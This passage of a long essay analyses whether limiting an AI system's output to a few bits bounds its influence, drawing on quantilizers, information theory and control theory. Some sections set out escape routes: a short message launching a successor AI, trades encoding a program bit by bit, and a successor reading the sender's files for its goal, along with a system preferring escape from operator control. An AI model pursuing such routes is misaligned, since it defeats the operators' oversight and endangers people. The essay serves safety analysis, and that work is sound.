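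Randomness in outcomes reduces the figure further. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 situations with eight actions and five outcomes, randomly generating the probability of each outcome after each action. Eight actions allow up to 3 bits, and five outcomes up to 2.3, but the average capacity was only 0.585 bits. Real environments aren't random tables, but the result gives some idea of how much ordinary noise can reduce a channel's capacity.

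### The choice of baseline

The most serious objection to the proofs about probability is that they depend on the reference distribution. A LessWrong reader, tgbrooks, pointed out (*All of tgbrooks's Comments + Replies*) that the game example relies on the unstated assumption that the player presses keys at random. If the reference is instead a keyboard that sends nothing because the player has walked away, any keystroke has probability zero, and pressing a single key counts as infinite optimization.

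The argument for the 2^n inequality shows exactly what goes wrong. Let the baseline draw output a with probability q(a) instead of 1 ÷ 2^n. The baseline probability of S is then the sum of q(a) × P(S | a), which is at least as large as any single term, so

P(S | a) ≤ B(S) ÷ q(a)

An output a can therefore exert at most log2(1 ÷ q(a)) bits of optimization, where q(a) is its probability under the baseline. If the baseline picks outputs uniformly at random, this limit is n bits for every output. If the baseline is the usual behaviour of a system that reports a mine shaft "safe" 99 times out of 100, the report "unsafe" can exert up to 6.6 bits, even though n is 1. If the baseline is always silence, every other output has q(a) = 0 and there is no limit.

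Among all baselines, the uniform draw gives the lowest limit that holds for every output, which is n bits. The probabilities q(a) must add up to 1 over 2^n outputs, so any baseline gives at least one output a probability of 1 ÷ 2^n or less, which makes its limit at least n. Operators who think silence is the natural default can use a baseline that is silent half the time and draws uniformly the other half. Every output then has a probability of at least 1 ÷ 2^(n+1), and the limit rises by only one bit.

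Another reader, kave, replied to tgbrooks that the reference means the probabilities that would hold without the optimizer. Kave thought the origin of those probabilities was outside Wentworth's work, much as it is a separate question in statistical physics. Wentworth agreed. Kave also suggested using the habits of an "instinctual" player as the reference, perhaps a simple model that predicts each keystroke from the last few. Scores would then be finite as long as the model gives every keystroke some chance, but an unusual sequence of keys could score far more than n bits.

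The opposite mistake is to count all physical states equally, as in the first section's example of the lamp and the car. For example, a button might either open or shut ten doors together. Ten doors have 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements, so "all open" is one in 1,024 and the button seems to exert 10 bits of optimization. But tossing a coin to decide whether to press it would open all the doors half the time, so the button exerts only 1 bit, and the other nine come from the person who wired the doors together. Wentworth's theorem doesn't cover the first calculation because it compares cases that differ only in the output, and no random choice of whether to press the button would leave the doors in independent positions.

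A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a similar example with two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Yudkowsky's measure, applied to all possible states, assigns the first button a vastly higher score, although both are equally easy to press. The commenter concluded that finding the right default distribution is more or less the whole problem. Another commenter objected that any measure based on probabilities makes a system look less like an optimizer the better people understand it, because its results stop being surprising. Someone replied that the measure is based on how surprising the result would be without an optimizer, so knowing about the optimizer doesn't change it.

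The default is much easier to settle for a system with a short output than for tacos. People can replace the system with a random number generator and keep the same lamps, staff and drills. That is a definite arrangement they could build, whatever they believe about the system.

Measures that depend on how good an outcome is have a further problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines another proposal by Wentworth, which converts a utility function, a numerical score for each outcome, into a probability distribution. Maximising the expected score is then the same as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome. But doubling all the scores doubles the number of bits, even though the preferences haven't changed.

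The measures give very different answers for a system that presses the button and opens the ten doors, where n is 1:

| Measure | Score | Does n limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability compared with random output | 1 bit | Yes, for every target |
| Divergence from random output | 1 bit | Yes, at every distance |
| Steering capacity | 1 bit | Yes |
| Share of all 1,024 door arrangements | 10 bits | No |
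| Divergence from silence, with the doors shut by default | infinite | No |
| Expected utility converted into bits | depends on the scale | No |

tgbrooks had a second complaint, which is that the bound becomes trivial once the reference is a uniform draw. If every output had a chance of 1 ÷ 2^n of coming up anyway, then whatever follows from it also had at least that chance, and nobody needs a theorem to see it. That is a fair description of the proof. But a limit that takes one line to prove is easy to check, and it replaces a question about an unknown and possibly very clever system with a question about random outputs, which people can study without trusting the system at all.

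When n is small, operators can study every output. If n is 10, there are only 1,024 possible outputs, and operators with a good simulation could test them all. If any of those outputs would lead to certain disaster, a random output would cause that disaster with probability at least 1/1,024. When n is 100, even a trillion random trials would almost certainly miss a single fatal message, so operators would have to estimate the probability of disaster from what they know about the outside world.

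## Why a choice among few futures can still be disastrous

Premise 4, that few bits of optimization mean limited influence, depends on the disaster's base rate, b, which is the chance of the same disaster if a random number generator replaced the system. By the 2^n inequality, the system can raise the probability of the disaster to at most min(1, 2^n × b). A small n therefore protects people only when b is also small enough.

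| Base rate b | 1 bit | 10 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | no protection |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | no protection | no protection |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | no protection | no protection | no protection |
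| 1 in 2 | no protection | no protection | no protection | no protection |

If the base rate b is 1/2, as for Yudkowsky's world-saving switch, limiting the output to a single bit gives no protection. Operators can also work backwards from the risk t they accept; n can then be at most log2(t ÷ b). A base rate of one in a billion and an accepted risk of one in a million allow about 10 bits, which multiply the base rate by 1,024. For a 500-token answer, with its ceiling of 8,500 bits, the same accepted risk would need a base rate below about 10^-2,565, which nobody could justify by studying the world.

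The limit also doesn't depend on how bad the disaster is, but operators can include severity by replacing the probability of disaster with the expected harm. The one-line proof still works as long as harm is never negative. If random outputs cause £50 of damage on average, a 10-bit system can cause at most £51,200 on average. When the harm is the loss of everything, the average under random outputs is tolerable only if b is tiny.

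A risk that has nothing to do with the system can make the limit look worse than it is. Suppose the mine has a 1% chance of flooding this year whatever the lamps show, and n is 10. The limit comes out as 1, although the system can't affect the flood at all. To fix this, let m be the probability of the disaster under the safest output, and subtract m from every term in the sum. The terms are still at least zero, so

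P(S | a) ≤ m + 2^n × (B(S) − m)

For the flood, B(S) equals m and the limit is 1%. The important quantity is the extra risk that random outputs add to the risk people already face.

### What a low base rate requires

Because b is the average probability of disaster over all 2^n outputs, 2^n × b is the sum of those probabilities. If every output either certainly causes the disaster or certainly doesn't, this sum is the number of fatal outputs, so a single fatal output raises the limit to 1. With n = 10, a base rate of one in a billion is much safer, because even the worst of the 1,024 messages has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster.

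Operators rarely know for certain what a message will do, so b usually includes their own uncertainty. Suppose an engineer judges that each of the 1,024 messages has a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off a disaster she hasn't thought of. The system may know exactly which message would do it, if any would, but the chance that any of them is disastrous in this way is still at most 1,024 × 10^-9, or about one in a million.

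Her one-in-a-billion figure is hard to justify, because people misread wiring diagrams far more often than that. If there is a 1% chance that she has misread this one, and half the messages would then be fatal, b is at least 0.5%, and the bound for 10 bits exceeds 100% and sets no limit. Applying the bound to each case separately gives a better answer. If she has misread the diagram, the system can cause the disaster for certain, and if she hasn't, it has about a one-in-a-million chance. The overall risk is about 1%, which is 10,000 times the risk she calculated, and almost all of it comes from the chance that she misread the diagram.

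A tiny base rate b can also be misleading when n is large. Most random strings are gibberish, which people ignore. Suppose a system writes 1,000 bits, 2^400 of the possible strings are plans that would work, and half of those are dangerous. A random string is then dangerous with probability b = 2^399 ÷ 2^1,000 = 2^-601. But 2^n × b = 2^1,000 × 2^-601 = 2^399, which is far above 1, so the bound gives no protection. If the operators remove the gibberish by letting the system choose only among working plans, n falls to 400 and b rises to 1/2, so the product is still 2^399.

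When operators compress a system's text to reduce n, they also raise the base rate b, because random codes decompress into fluent prose instead of noise, and people act on fluent prose. An operator therefore can't combine an n measured after compression with a base rate measured on random characters.

### How often working plans are dangerous

People who ask a system for a plan want one that works, so the useful figure is the fraction of working plans that are dangerous. Researchers disagree strongly about how large this fraction is for ambitious goals.

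Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers a randomly chosen plan in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). The plan is drawn from every plan that could be written down, weighted by length, and all we know about it is that it would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would be dangerous. He thinks the danger comes from the sequence of actions itself, which has to push the world into a state that is very hard to reach, and doesn't depend on the planner being an agent or self-aware.

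*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post that paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, considers every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans fail. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. There are many ways to acquire resources, and most are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to be chosen quite precisely to respect them. Wentworth thinks people imagine that perhaps half of 100 plans from an oracle would be reasonable, when they might have to read an enormous number to find one.

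Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated these questions with Yudkowsky, replied that the argument has the same structure if "cure cancer" becomes "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs win without seizing anything. He thought the argument very probably failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and guessed that it failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. The argument therefore needs a way to determine where, between chess and the galaxy, plans become dangerous, and Ngo couldn't find one in the post.

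Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On this view, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves a lot of contact with people. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times it. A third commenter argued that even chess stops being safe if the plan covers everything that affects the result. If the grandmaster had an affair in Madrid and would rather lose than have it come out, the plan most likely to win might be to ask him how his trip there went.

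Ngo agreed that an extremely capable agent would do undesirable things when given almost any task. But he hoped that the first systems able to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world than at science, just as chess programs are much worse at it than at chess. Yudkowsky, as Ngo described him, thinks intelligence and agency are too closely linked for this hope to be realistic. Neither offered a measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could sample working plans for a goal that nobody has achieved.

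The source of the plans also affects the answer. A critic commenting on Bensinger's essay pointed out that training doesn't pick a neural network at random from all those that perform well, because the usual training method favours simple ones. The critic wasn't sure how much this mattered to the essay, but it could matter a great deal for a base rate. Operators who let a system choose among drafts need to know how often the source of those drafts produces dangerous ones, and that rate may be quite different in a random sample of all working plans.

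Reviewers can lower the base rate by rejecting plans that look dangerous, but the rate among the plans they approve still depends on the rate they started with. Suppose they catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous plans and pass every safe one. If half of all plans are dangerous, about 0.1% of the approved plans are. A system choosing among eight of these can cause a disaster with probability at most 0.8%, even if it knows exactly which dangerous plans the reviewers missed. If only one plan in a million is safe, about 1,000 dangerous plans are approved for every safe one, so even a random choice among the approved plans is almost certainly disastrous.

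### Quantilizers

The bound is more useful when people know in advance that the options are nearly safe. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, designed a type of agent called a quantilizer around this condition. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, the agent starts from a distribution γ over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

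Taylor proved that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of relying on γ. The proof takes two steps. Since the quantilizer only redistributes probability within the top fraction, it gives an action a at most γ(a) ÷ q. Multiplying by the cost of each action and summing gives

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody thought to write down. A 0.1-quantilizer can be at most 10 times as costly as γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

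The n-bit bound is the case where γ is uniform over 2^n outputs and q is 2^-n. An n-bit system can't give any output a probability above 1, which is 2^n times the output's probability under γ. Conversely, if the system and the people outside share a long list of actions drawn at random from γ, the system can name the first one in the top fraction q with about log2(1/q) bits, so a 0.01-quantilizer makes a choice of about 7 bits.

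Taylor also showed that no agent can do better than a quantilizer under this guarantee. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, so an agent can take each action a with probability at most γ(a) ÷ q. The best agent gives the highest-ranked actions this maximum probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with choosing from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but an agent that optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only from bad apples. Suppose the heap holds 10,000 apples and the rotten one is the shiniest. An agent that always takes the shiniest apple will take the rotten one. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 shiniest, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of taking the rotten one, which is 100 times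 the chance with a random pick from the whole heap.

Nearly everything therefore depends on γ, and nobody knows how to write down a trustworthy distribution over useful actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a LessWrong post, treats a language model trained on human writing and asked how a good person would accomplish the task as the natural substitute. The post warns that the model may imitate someone who only thinks they are good. Asking about an unusually capable person gives better answers but also raises the odds of bad ones, such as a brilliant biologist's invention that makes engineered pandemics easier. This request raises b in the bound before the system has chosen anything.

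The author concluded that quantilizing adds little, because it makes a model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. It also takes a lot of computation, since a simple quantilizer has to generate and rank many drafts, about a million per answer for 20 bits of selection. One reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of system, not to make such models safer. Another noted that the guarantee fails if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit, because one very rare action could then make the average harm under γ enormous.

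Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in γ are very good or very bad. For example, suppose a trader's usual bets each either gain £100 or lose £90, with equal probability. The average bet makes money, but if only losses are counted, the average is £45 per bet, and a 0.01-quantilizer is only guaranteed to keep that figure to at most £4,500. The gains that made those losses acceptable may not remain, because the quantilizer selects bets according to a goal that may differ from the trader's.

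Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A system that picks from the top eighth of actions in each of two games can choose a dangerous pair of actions up to 64 times as often as γ would. If it instead picks once from the top eighth of all pairs, the limit is 8 times. Bits add up across games as they do across questions, so two choices of 3 bits each (log2 8 = 3) make 6 bits.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind doubt that limiting an agent's optimization would be worthwhile. They expect it to reduce performance a lot, because it restricts planning and execution in general. Keeping n small has a similar drawback, because the 2^n inequality limits good outcomes too.

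### Short answers about secret data

Statisticians use the same limit in a setting where they can calculate the base rate. Analysts who try many ideas on one set of data will eventually find a pattern that is pure luck. David Freedman demonstrated this with simulated data on unrelated variables. He kept the variables that happened to look significant, ran a standard regression on them alone, and got results that falsely looked like discoveries. To avoid this, analysts keep back some data for a final test. But each time they adjust their model to a test result, they learn a little about the test data, and the test becomes less independent.

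Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved that short answers limit the risk of false findings. Suppose a program reads the secret test data and sends the analyst one of 2^k messages, which the analyst uses to choose the next analysis. Suppose also that if any one of these messages were fixed before the data were randomly sampled, the chance of a false finding would be at most β. Then the overall chance of a false finding is at most 2^k × β. The proof adds up the probabilities over all the messages, as the proof of the 2^n inequality does. The bound holds for any program, including one designed to mislead the analyst. With several rounds of messages, 2^k is replaced by the product of the numbers of possible messages in each round.

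Suppose an analyst measures a model's accuracy on a test set of 4,000 cases. By a standard inequality that Dwork and colleagues quote, the chance that the measured accuracy of a fixed model is 5 percentage points or more too high is at most e^(−2 × 0.05² × 4,000) = e^−20, or about two in a billion. If the analyst has already learned 10 bits about the test data, this limit rises to about two in a million. After 20 bits it is about 0.2%, and after 30 bits it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The analyst can make up for each extra bit by adding about 139 test cases.

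The operators of an AI system cannot lower the base rate by enlarging a sample. They would need a base rate for each output, calculated over everything they don't know about the world. The mathematics is the same for statisticians, but they can prove how rarely a fixed analysis will mislead them because they collected their data at random. An operator has to argue for each output's b from engineering and judgement.

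Dwork and colleagues also warn against measuring the channel by its average information, which has the same weakness as the divergence in Wentworth's theorem. A message with 10 bits of mutual information can raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion event to as much as 12.5%. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same group, notes that Russo and Zou obtained guarantees from mutual information, but those guarantees concern the expected error and don't ensure that rare events remain unlikely.

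One of their methods could help operators whose system answers very often. The analyst asks many yes/no questions about the test data but expects almost all the replies to be uneventful, so the full set of replies can be described briefly. An operator could do the same with a system that reports daily on a mine shaft by either sounding an alarm or not. If the company disconnects the system after its fifth alarm, 1,000 daily reports can form only about 8.3 trillion different sequences. That makes n about 43 for the whole period, compared with 1,000 if there is no limit on alarms.

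### Seven bits and a thermostat

In the examples so far, the message has mostly led to one decision. A short message can also start a process that keeps making decisions after the message ends. Suppose a thermostat reads a building's temperature every ten minutes and turns the heater on or off. An AI system sends a single 7-bit message that sets the thermostat to one of 128 temperatures.

The thermostat then makes 6 × 24 × 365 = 52,560 on-off corrections in a year. The building stays close to the chosen temperature through frosts and heatwaves, which random switching would almost never achieve. A system that controlled the heater directly, without the thermostat, would need up to 52,560 bits of output to do the same, and it would also need to know the weather. The thermostat gets that information from its own sensor every ten minutes, not from the 7-bit message.

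W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, explained in 1956 how much a controller can do with a given number of responses. He called the result the law of requisite variety. In bits, it is

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

where H is entropy. The law assumes that for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Someone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance, so the disturbance can't have more entropy than the response and the outcome put together.

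Suppose a cold draught is equally likely to come in or not in every ten-minute period, so that a year of draughts has 52,560 bits of entropy. If the system sets the heating once with its 7-bit message and nothing reacts to the draughts, at least 52,553 bits of uncertainty remain in the year's temperatures. A thermostat that turns the heating on or off in every period has enough responses to remove all of it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a form of the law that fits this case, in which the information available limits the amount of appropriate selection. The system and the thermostat together have a great deal of information available, almost none of which passed through the message.

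Principia Cybernetica Web's longer entry, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, questions how far the law reaches. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it copes with a complicated environment of food and poisons. This case looks much like the thermostat's, because the bacterium makes the choice repeatedly. At one choice a second, it has 2^3,600 possible sequences of choices in an hour. The entry's other example, buffering, is a real exception. Thick walls keep a building's temperature steady without any controller. Many different draughts then lead to the same temperature, so the law's assumption fails.

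None of this violates the 2^n inequality, since a random dial setting would also give the building a steady temperature. But in each of the 128 futures, the thermostat works for a year to keep the world in a particular state, and whether that is harmless depends on who built the thermostat.

An AI system that sets a thermostat with a 7-bit message can choose among 128 settings. If the dial runs in quarter-degree steps from 5 °C to 36.75 °C, the worst the system can do is make the staff uncomfortable. If the dial runs in whole degrees from 0 °C to 127 °C, the heater is powerful enough to reach every setting, and any temperature above 50 °C is deadly for people inside, then 77 of the 128 settings are fatal and b is about 60%. The system exerts at most 7 bits of optimization with either dial, and the second is more dangerous because of the range the manufacturer chose.

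People who connect an AI system to something decide which futures its output can select, and they usually have less idea of the range when that thing is more capable than a thermostat. A 7-bit message can pick one of 128 standing orders for a warehouse, a trading desk or an army. The more freely the people or machines who carry out the orders interpret them, the harder it becomes to list the 128 futures and check them.

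### A few lines of code

The extreme case is a message that starts another AI system. A reader of Wentworth's theorem imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code, enough to start a superintelligence that then optimizes every aspect of the world. The theorem's measure counts this as fairly little optimization, because the chance of producing those lines at random isn't that small given how much they change.

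A program of 300 characters, chosen from the 95 on a standard keyboard, takes about 2,000 bits. That fits easily in one page of free text but is far too long for the mining company's lamps. A system with a short output could still send such a program over many answers, or name one that already exists. Taylor described how a system could send one by accident. A stock-trading system decides once a minute whether to buy or sell one share, which is a 1-bit choice. A computer elsewhere records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. That file can be the source code of a dangerous AI, even though each decision looks harmless because a coin toss would have made the same trade half the time.

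Wentworth agreed with the reader about the few lines of code, but answered that the sender would need more bits to choose the new system's goal. He concluded that, without more bits, nobody can steer the world to a specific target that it wasn't already likely to hit.

His reply is correct about specific targets. Suppose one of the 1,024 possible 10-bit messages starts a powerful successor, whose goal is drawn at random from a million equally likely ones. A system with a 10-bit output that wants one particular goal to win can start the successor, but it has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting that goal. If 90% of the goals are ruinous for people, the same message causes a disaster with probability 90%. A random message would do so with probability of only about 0.09%, so the 10 bits multiply the risk by 1,024. People worried about losing control of the future care about the 90%, and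 it makes little difference to them which of the 900,000 ruinous goals wins.

How reassuring the reply is therefore depends on how common dangerous outcomes are, which Wentworth's side and Ngo's dispute. If nearly every successor that works would be dangerous, a sender can cause harm without using any bits to choose a goal. If most would be harmless, a sender who wants harm has to use some of its bits to select a dangerous one, so the limit offers some protection.

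The reply includes another reason for reassurance, which depends on the system's motives. A system that wants something specific has little to gain from starting a successor that would probably want something else and compete with it, so it might well prefer to do nothing. But a system might instead expect any successor to be better for it than staying under its operators' control, and operators can't rule that out without knowing what it wants.

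Specifying a goal may also take few extra bits. Choosing among 1,024 goals takes 10 bits, which adds half a percent to a 2,000-bit program. The sender doesn't need to describe the goal in the message at all if it is recorded somewhere else. The code could instruct the successor to read the sender's files and pursue whatever goal they specify. Operators could block this by keeping the successor away from those files, so the sealed room has to keep outsiders from reading the system as well as keep the system from reaching them.

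MIRI's announcement of quantilizers discusses the related danger that an agent satisfied with a good-enough result might still build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer avoids this as long as such a step is very unlikely under γ. If people choosing actions in the ordinary way would start a dangerous successor one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10 million. That limit rises if people begin routinely letting software agents start other agents, even if the system and the length of its messages stay the same. The mining company's three lamps can't start a successor today because only a drilling crew with a card reads them, but they could if someone pointed a camera at the lamps and let a software agent act on what it saw.

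## How foresight decides how much of the limit is reached

The 2^n inequality limits how likely a disaster can become, even under the worst output. A system that wants to send that output has to know which one it is. An outside observer can count n by looking at the lamps, the dial or the text box, but how much the system steers within the limit depends on its foresight.

### One hidden switch

In Wentworth's smallest example, the world contains a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The system outputs one bit, and the outcome is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Many staircase lights work this way, with one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and come on only when the switches are in different positions.

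Suppose the system controls the downstairs switch, and somebody has set the upstairs one by tossing a coin. If the system can't see the upstairs switch, the light comes on half the time whichever way the system sets its own. An observer who sees only the light learns nothing about the system's goal, so the system's steering capacity is 0 bits. If the system can see the upstairs switch, it can choose whether the light is on, so its steering capacity is 1 bit, even though n is 1 in both cases.

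Influence over the light depends on knowing the position of the upstairs switch. A child who has just come down the stairs knows it and has complete influence, while a system that understands every law of electricity but doesn't know it has none.

### Twenty hidden switches

Now suppose the system controls the downstairs switches of 20 separate staircases, so n is 20. Coin tosses have set the upstairs switches, and the system guesses each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It wants a particular pattern of lights, so it sets each downstairs switch to suit its guess, and each light comes out as it wanted with probability p. The lights then carry the system's goal in the way that a noisy telegraph line carries a message, and the capacity of such a line is a standard result:

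steering capacity = 20 × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = p·log2(1/p) + (1 − p)·log2(1/(1 − p))

H(p) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability p. It is 1 bit when p is one half and falls to zero as the guesses become certain.

| Accuracy of each guess | Steering capacity (bits) | Chance of the exact pattern it wants | Bits of optimization towards that pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
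| 100% | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 99% | 18.4 | 82% | 19.7 |
| 89% | 10 | 9.7% | 16.6 |
| 75% | 3.8 | 0.3% | 11.7 |
| 55% | 0.14 | 1 in 156,000 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0 |

A system that guesses right 89% of the time has lost half its steering capacity, and one that guesses right 55% of the time has lost nearly all of it. The last column falls more slowly because it concerns one target, while steering capacity is an average over every target the system might have. At 55% the system still makes its chosen pattern 6.7 times as likely as coin tosses would. If that pattern set off a disaster, the probability of the disaster would rise from about one in a million to about six in a million. A steering capacity close to zero is therefore less reassuring about rare events than it appears.

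Steering capacity depends on how the errors are correlated as well as on how accurate each guess is. Suppose the system works from a plan of the building that is correct with probability 89% and otherwise shows every upstairs switch the wrong way round. Each guess is still right 89% of the time, but the only uncertainty is whether the plan is reversed, which amounts to half a bit. The steering capacity is therefore 19.5 bits, instead of the 10 bits available when the errors are independent. In both cases, it equals 20 bits minus the remaining uncertainty about the upstairs switches.

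### What a controller gains by looking

The staircase lights suggest a general rule, that a bit of knowledge buys a bit of control. In Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved a version of it. They compared open-loop control, in which a controller acts without observing the system it controls, with closed-loop control, in which it acts on observations. Their measure of control is the entropy that the controller removes. If X is the state of the system beforehand, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards, then

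H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_open is the most entropy any open-loop controller could remove, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action, which measures how much the controller has learned.

The first proof treated the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed world whose total entropy stays the same. In 2004 the same two authors gave a simpler one, in Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Fix one action c. Among the occasions on which the controller chooses c, it treats every state alike, so it behaves exactly like an open-loop controller that starts from a narrower range of states. It can therefore remove at most ΔH_open on those occasions:

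H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − ΔH_open

Averaging over the actions gives H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open. Learning the action can't raise the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C), and therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X | C) = I(X;C).

Some actions can reduce uncertainty without any information about the current state. A command that erases a disk leaves it blank whatever was on it, so a blind controller can remove all the uncertainty about its contents. Flipping a switch only exchanges its two states, so ΔH_open is zero, and any reduction in uncertainty has to come from observing the switch first.

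Touchette and Lloyd worked through an example of this second case with a noisy sensor. A controller can leave a bit alone or flip it, and its sensor misreads the bit with probability e. The controller flips the bit whenever the sensor shows 1, so the bit ends at 0 with probability 1 − e, and its remaining entropy is H(e). If the bit was equally likely to start at 0 or 1, the controller removes 1 − H(e) bits of entropy, which equals the information the sensor supplied. With a sensor that errs 11% of the time, this is about half a bit.

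A controller can easily fall short of the theorem's maximum. Suppose the bit starts at 1 only 10% of the time. The same sensor now supplies about 0.2 bits of information. A controller that follows the sensor ends with the bit at 0 in 89% of cases, compared with 90% if it did nothing. Even when the sensor shows 1, the bit is slightly more likely to be 0, so the reading should never change the decision.

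A controller's foresight also includes knowing how far to trust its information. Suppose a drill head's deviation from its planned line follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the gauge that measures the deviation has an independent error of the same size. The reading carries half a bit of information about the true position. A driller who corrects by the full reading gains nothing, because this replaces the drill's error with an equally large gauge error. Correcting by half the reading cuts the typical error to about 0.71 metres, a half-bit improvement and the most the reading allows.

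The theorem is also only about how predictable the result is. A sensor that is always wrong does as well as a perfect one, since the bit then always ends at 1. And the mining company can make next year's output of ore perfectly predictable by closing the mine, without knowing any geology. ΔH_open is then so large that we can't use the theorem to work out what a successful prospector must know. The theorem also applies to only one round of looking and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several rounds "very weak" because adding up the information from each round leaves out what the controller remembers from earlier ones, so some strategies can break the bound. Touchette and Lloyd fixed this for each round by measuring only the information that the controller's past actions don't already contain.

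### Fifty bits that unlock a million

In 2023 Wentworth conjectured a similar rule, that observing k extra bits lets a system steer by at most k extra bits. The staircase light fits this rule exactly. Wentworth then built on a reader's suggestions to find a counterexample.

Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a channel. The system outputs a million-bit message and a 50-bit guess at the password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it correctly with probability 2^-50, or about one in a quadrillion, so its steering capacity is about 1,000,000 × 2^-50 bits, roughly a billionth of a bit. Knowing the 50 bits of the password raises that capacity to a million bits.

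Each bit of the password that the system learns doubles its chance of guessing the rest, and so doubles its steering capacity. When it knows 30 of the 50 bits, it can steer by about 1 bit. With 40 it can steer by nearly 1,000 bits, and with 49 by 500,000. Learning the last bit adds as much capacity as learning all the others combined. Anyone who measured the system's influence when it knew only 30 bits would have concluded that it was almost powerless.

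All of this is consistent with the n-bit limit. The output includes the guess as well as the message, so n is 1,000,050, and the steering capacity is below that. The 2^n inequality also holds. Random output would deliver one particular million-bit message with probability 2^-1,000,050, while a system that has the password delivers it for certain, which raises the probability by a factor of exactly 2^n.

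The system without the password delivers its chosen message with probability 2^-50, which by the same calculation is already a million doublings of the baseline probability. Measured against a single target, knowing the password therefore adds only 50 bits of optimization.

This holds in general. Suppose a system can make one of 2^k different observations. A blind system can draw one of those 2^k at random and act as if it had seen it. Whatever the true observation is, the blind system's pick matches it with probability 1 ÷ 2^k, and it then does as well as the system that really looked. So for any target S,

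P(S | system that looks) ≤ 2^k × P(S | best blind system)

Wentworth's conjecture is therefore true for the probability of any one outcome and false for steering capacity. The results differ because a channel that works once in a quadrillion tries carries almost no information on average, however long the message. For a safety limit, the probability of a disaster is the more useful quantity, and k bits of knowledge can multiply it by at most 2^k.

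The password example takes a little more work to reconcile with Touchette and Lloyd. Suppose the channel leads to a register of a million random bits, and the right password lets a controller overwrite them all with zeros. A blind controller removes almost no entropy, while one that has seen the password removes a million bits, which seems to be a gain of far more than the 50 bits it learned.

But ΔH_open is the most that blind control can achieve from any starting distribution, including those in which the password is known. If the password were certain to be fifty zeros, a blind controller could always enter it and clear the whole register. So ΔH_open is a million bits, the theorem allows 1,000,050, and the example is consistent with it. Touchette and Lloyd explain that the maximum has to cover all these starting points because a controller that has looked faces a narrower set of possibilities,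 on which blind action may work much better. Their 2000 summary, that each bit gathered buys at most one bit beyond open-loop control, is easy to misread as a comparison with blind control from the actual starting point, which can achieve far less than ΔH_open, as in the password example.

### What else the password holder has to know

In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), the LessWrong user dr s replied to Wentworth by asking what else the holder of a password needs to have so much influence. The post models the world as a string of bits that changes by reversible rules, since the laws of physics don't destroy information at the microscopic level. Each step applies a logic gate to three bits, so describing a step means giving three addresses. In a world of a million bits, each address takes 20 bits, so a step takes 60 bits to describe.

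A lock that protects 1,000 bits has to move them into place one at a time, which takes at least 1,000 steps. Written out in full, its rules therefore come to at least 60,000 bits, far more than the 1,000 bits of optimization that the key releases. The lock's builder also had to supply prepared bits, set to 0 and 1 beforehand, which the lock uses up because a reversible world can't erase what was in the target region.

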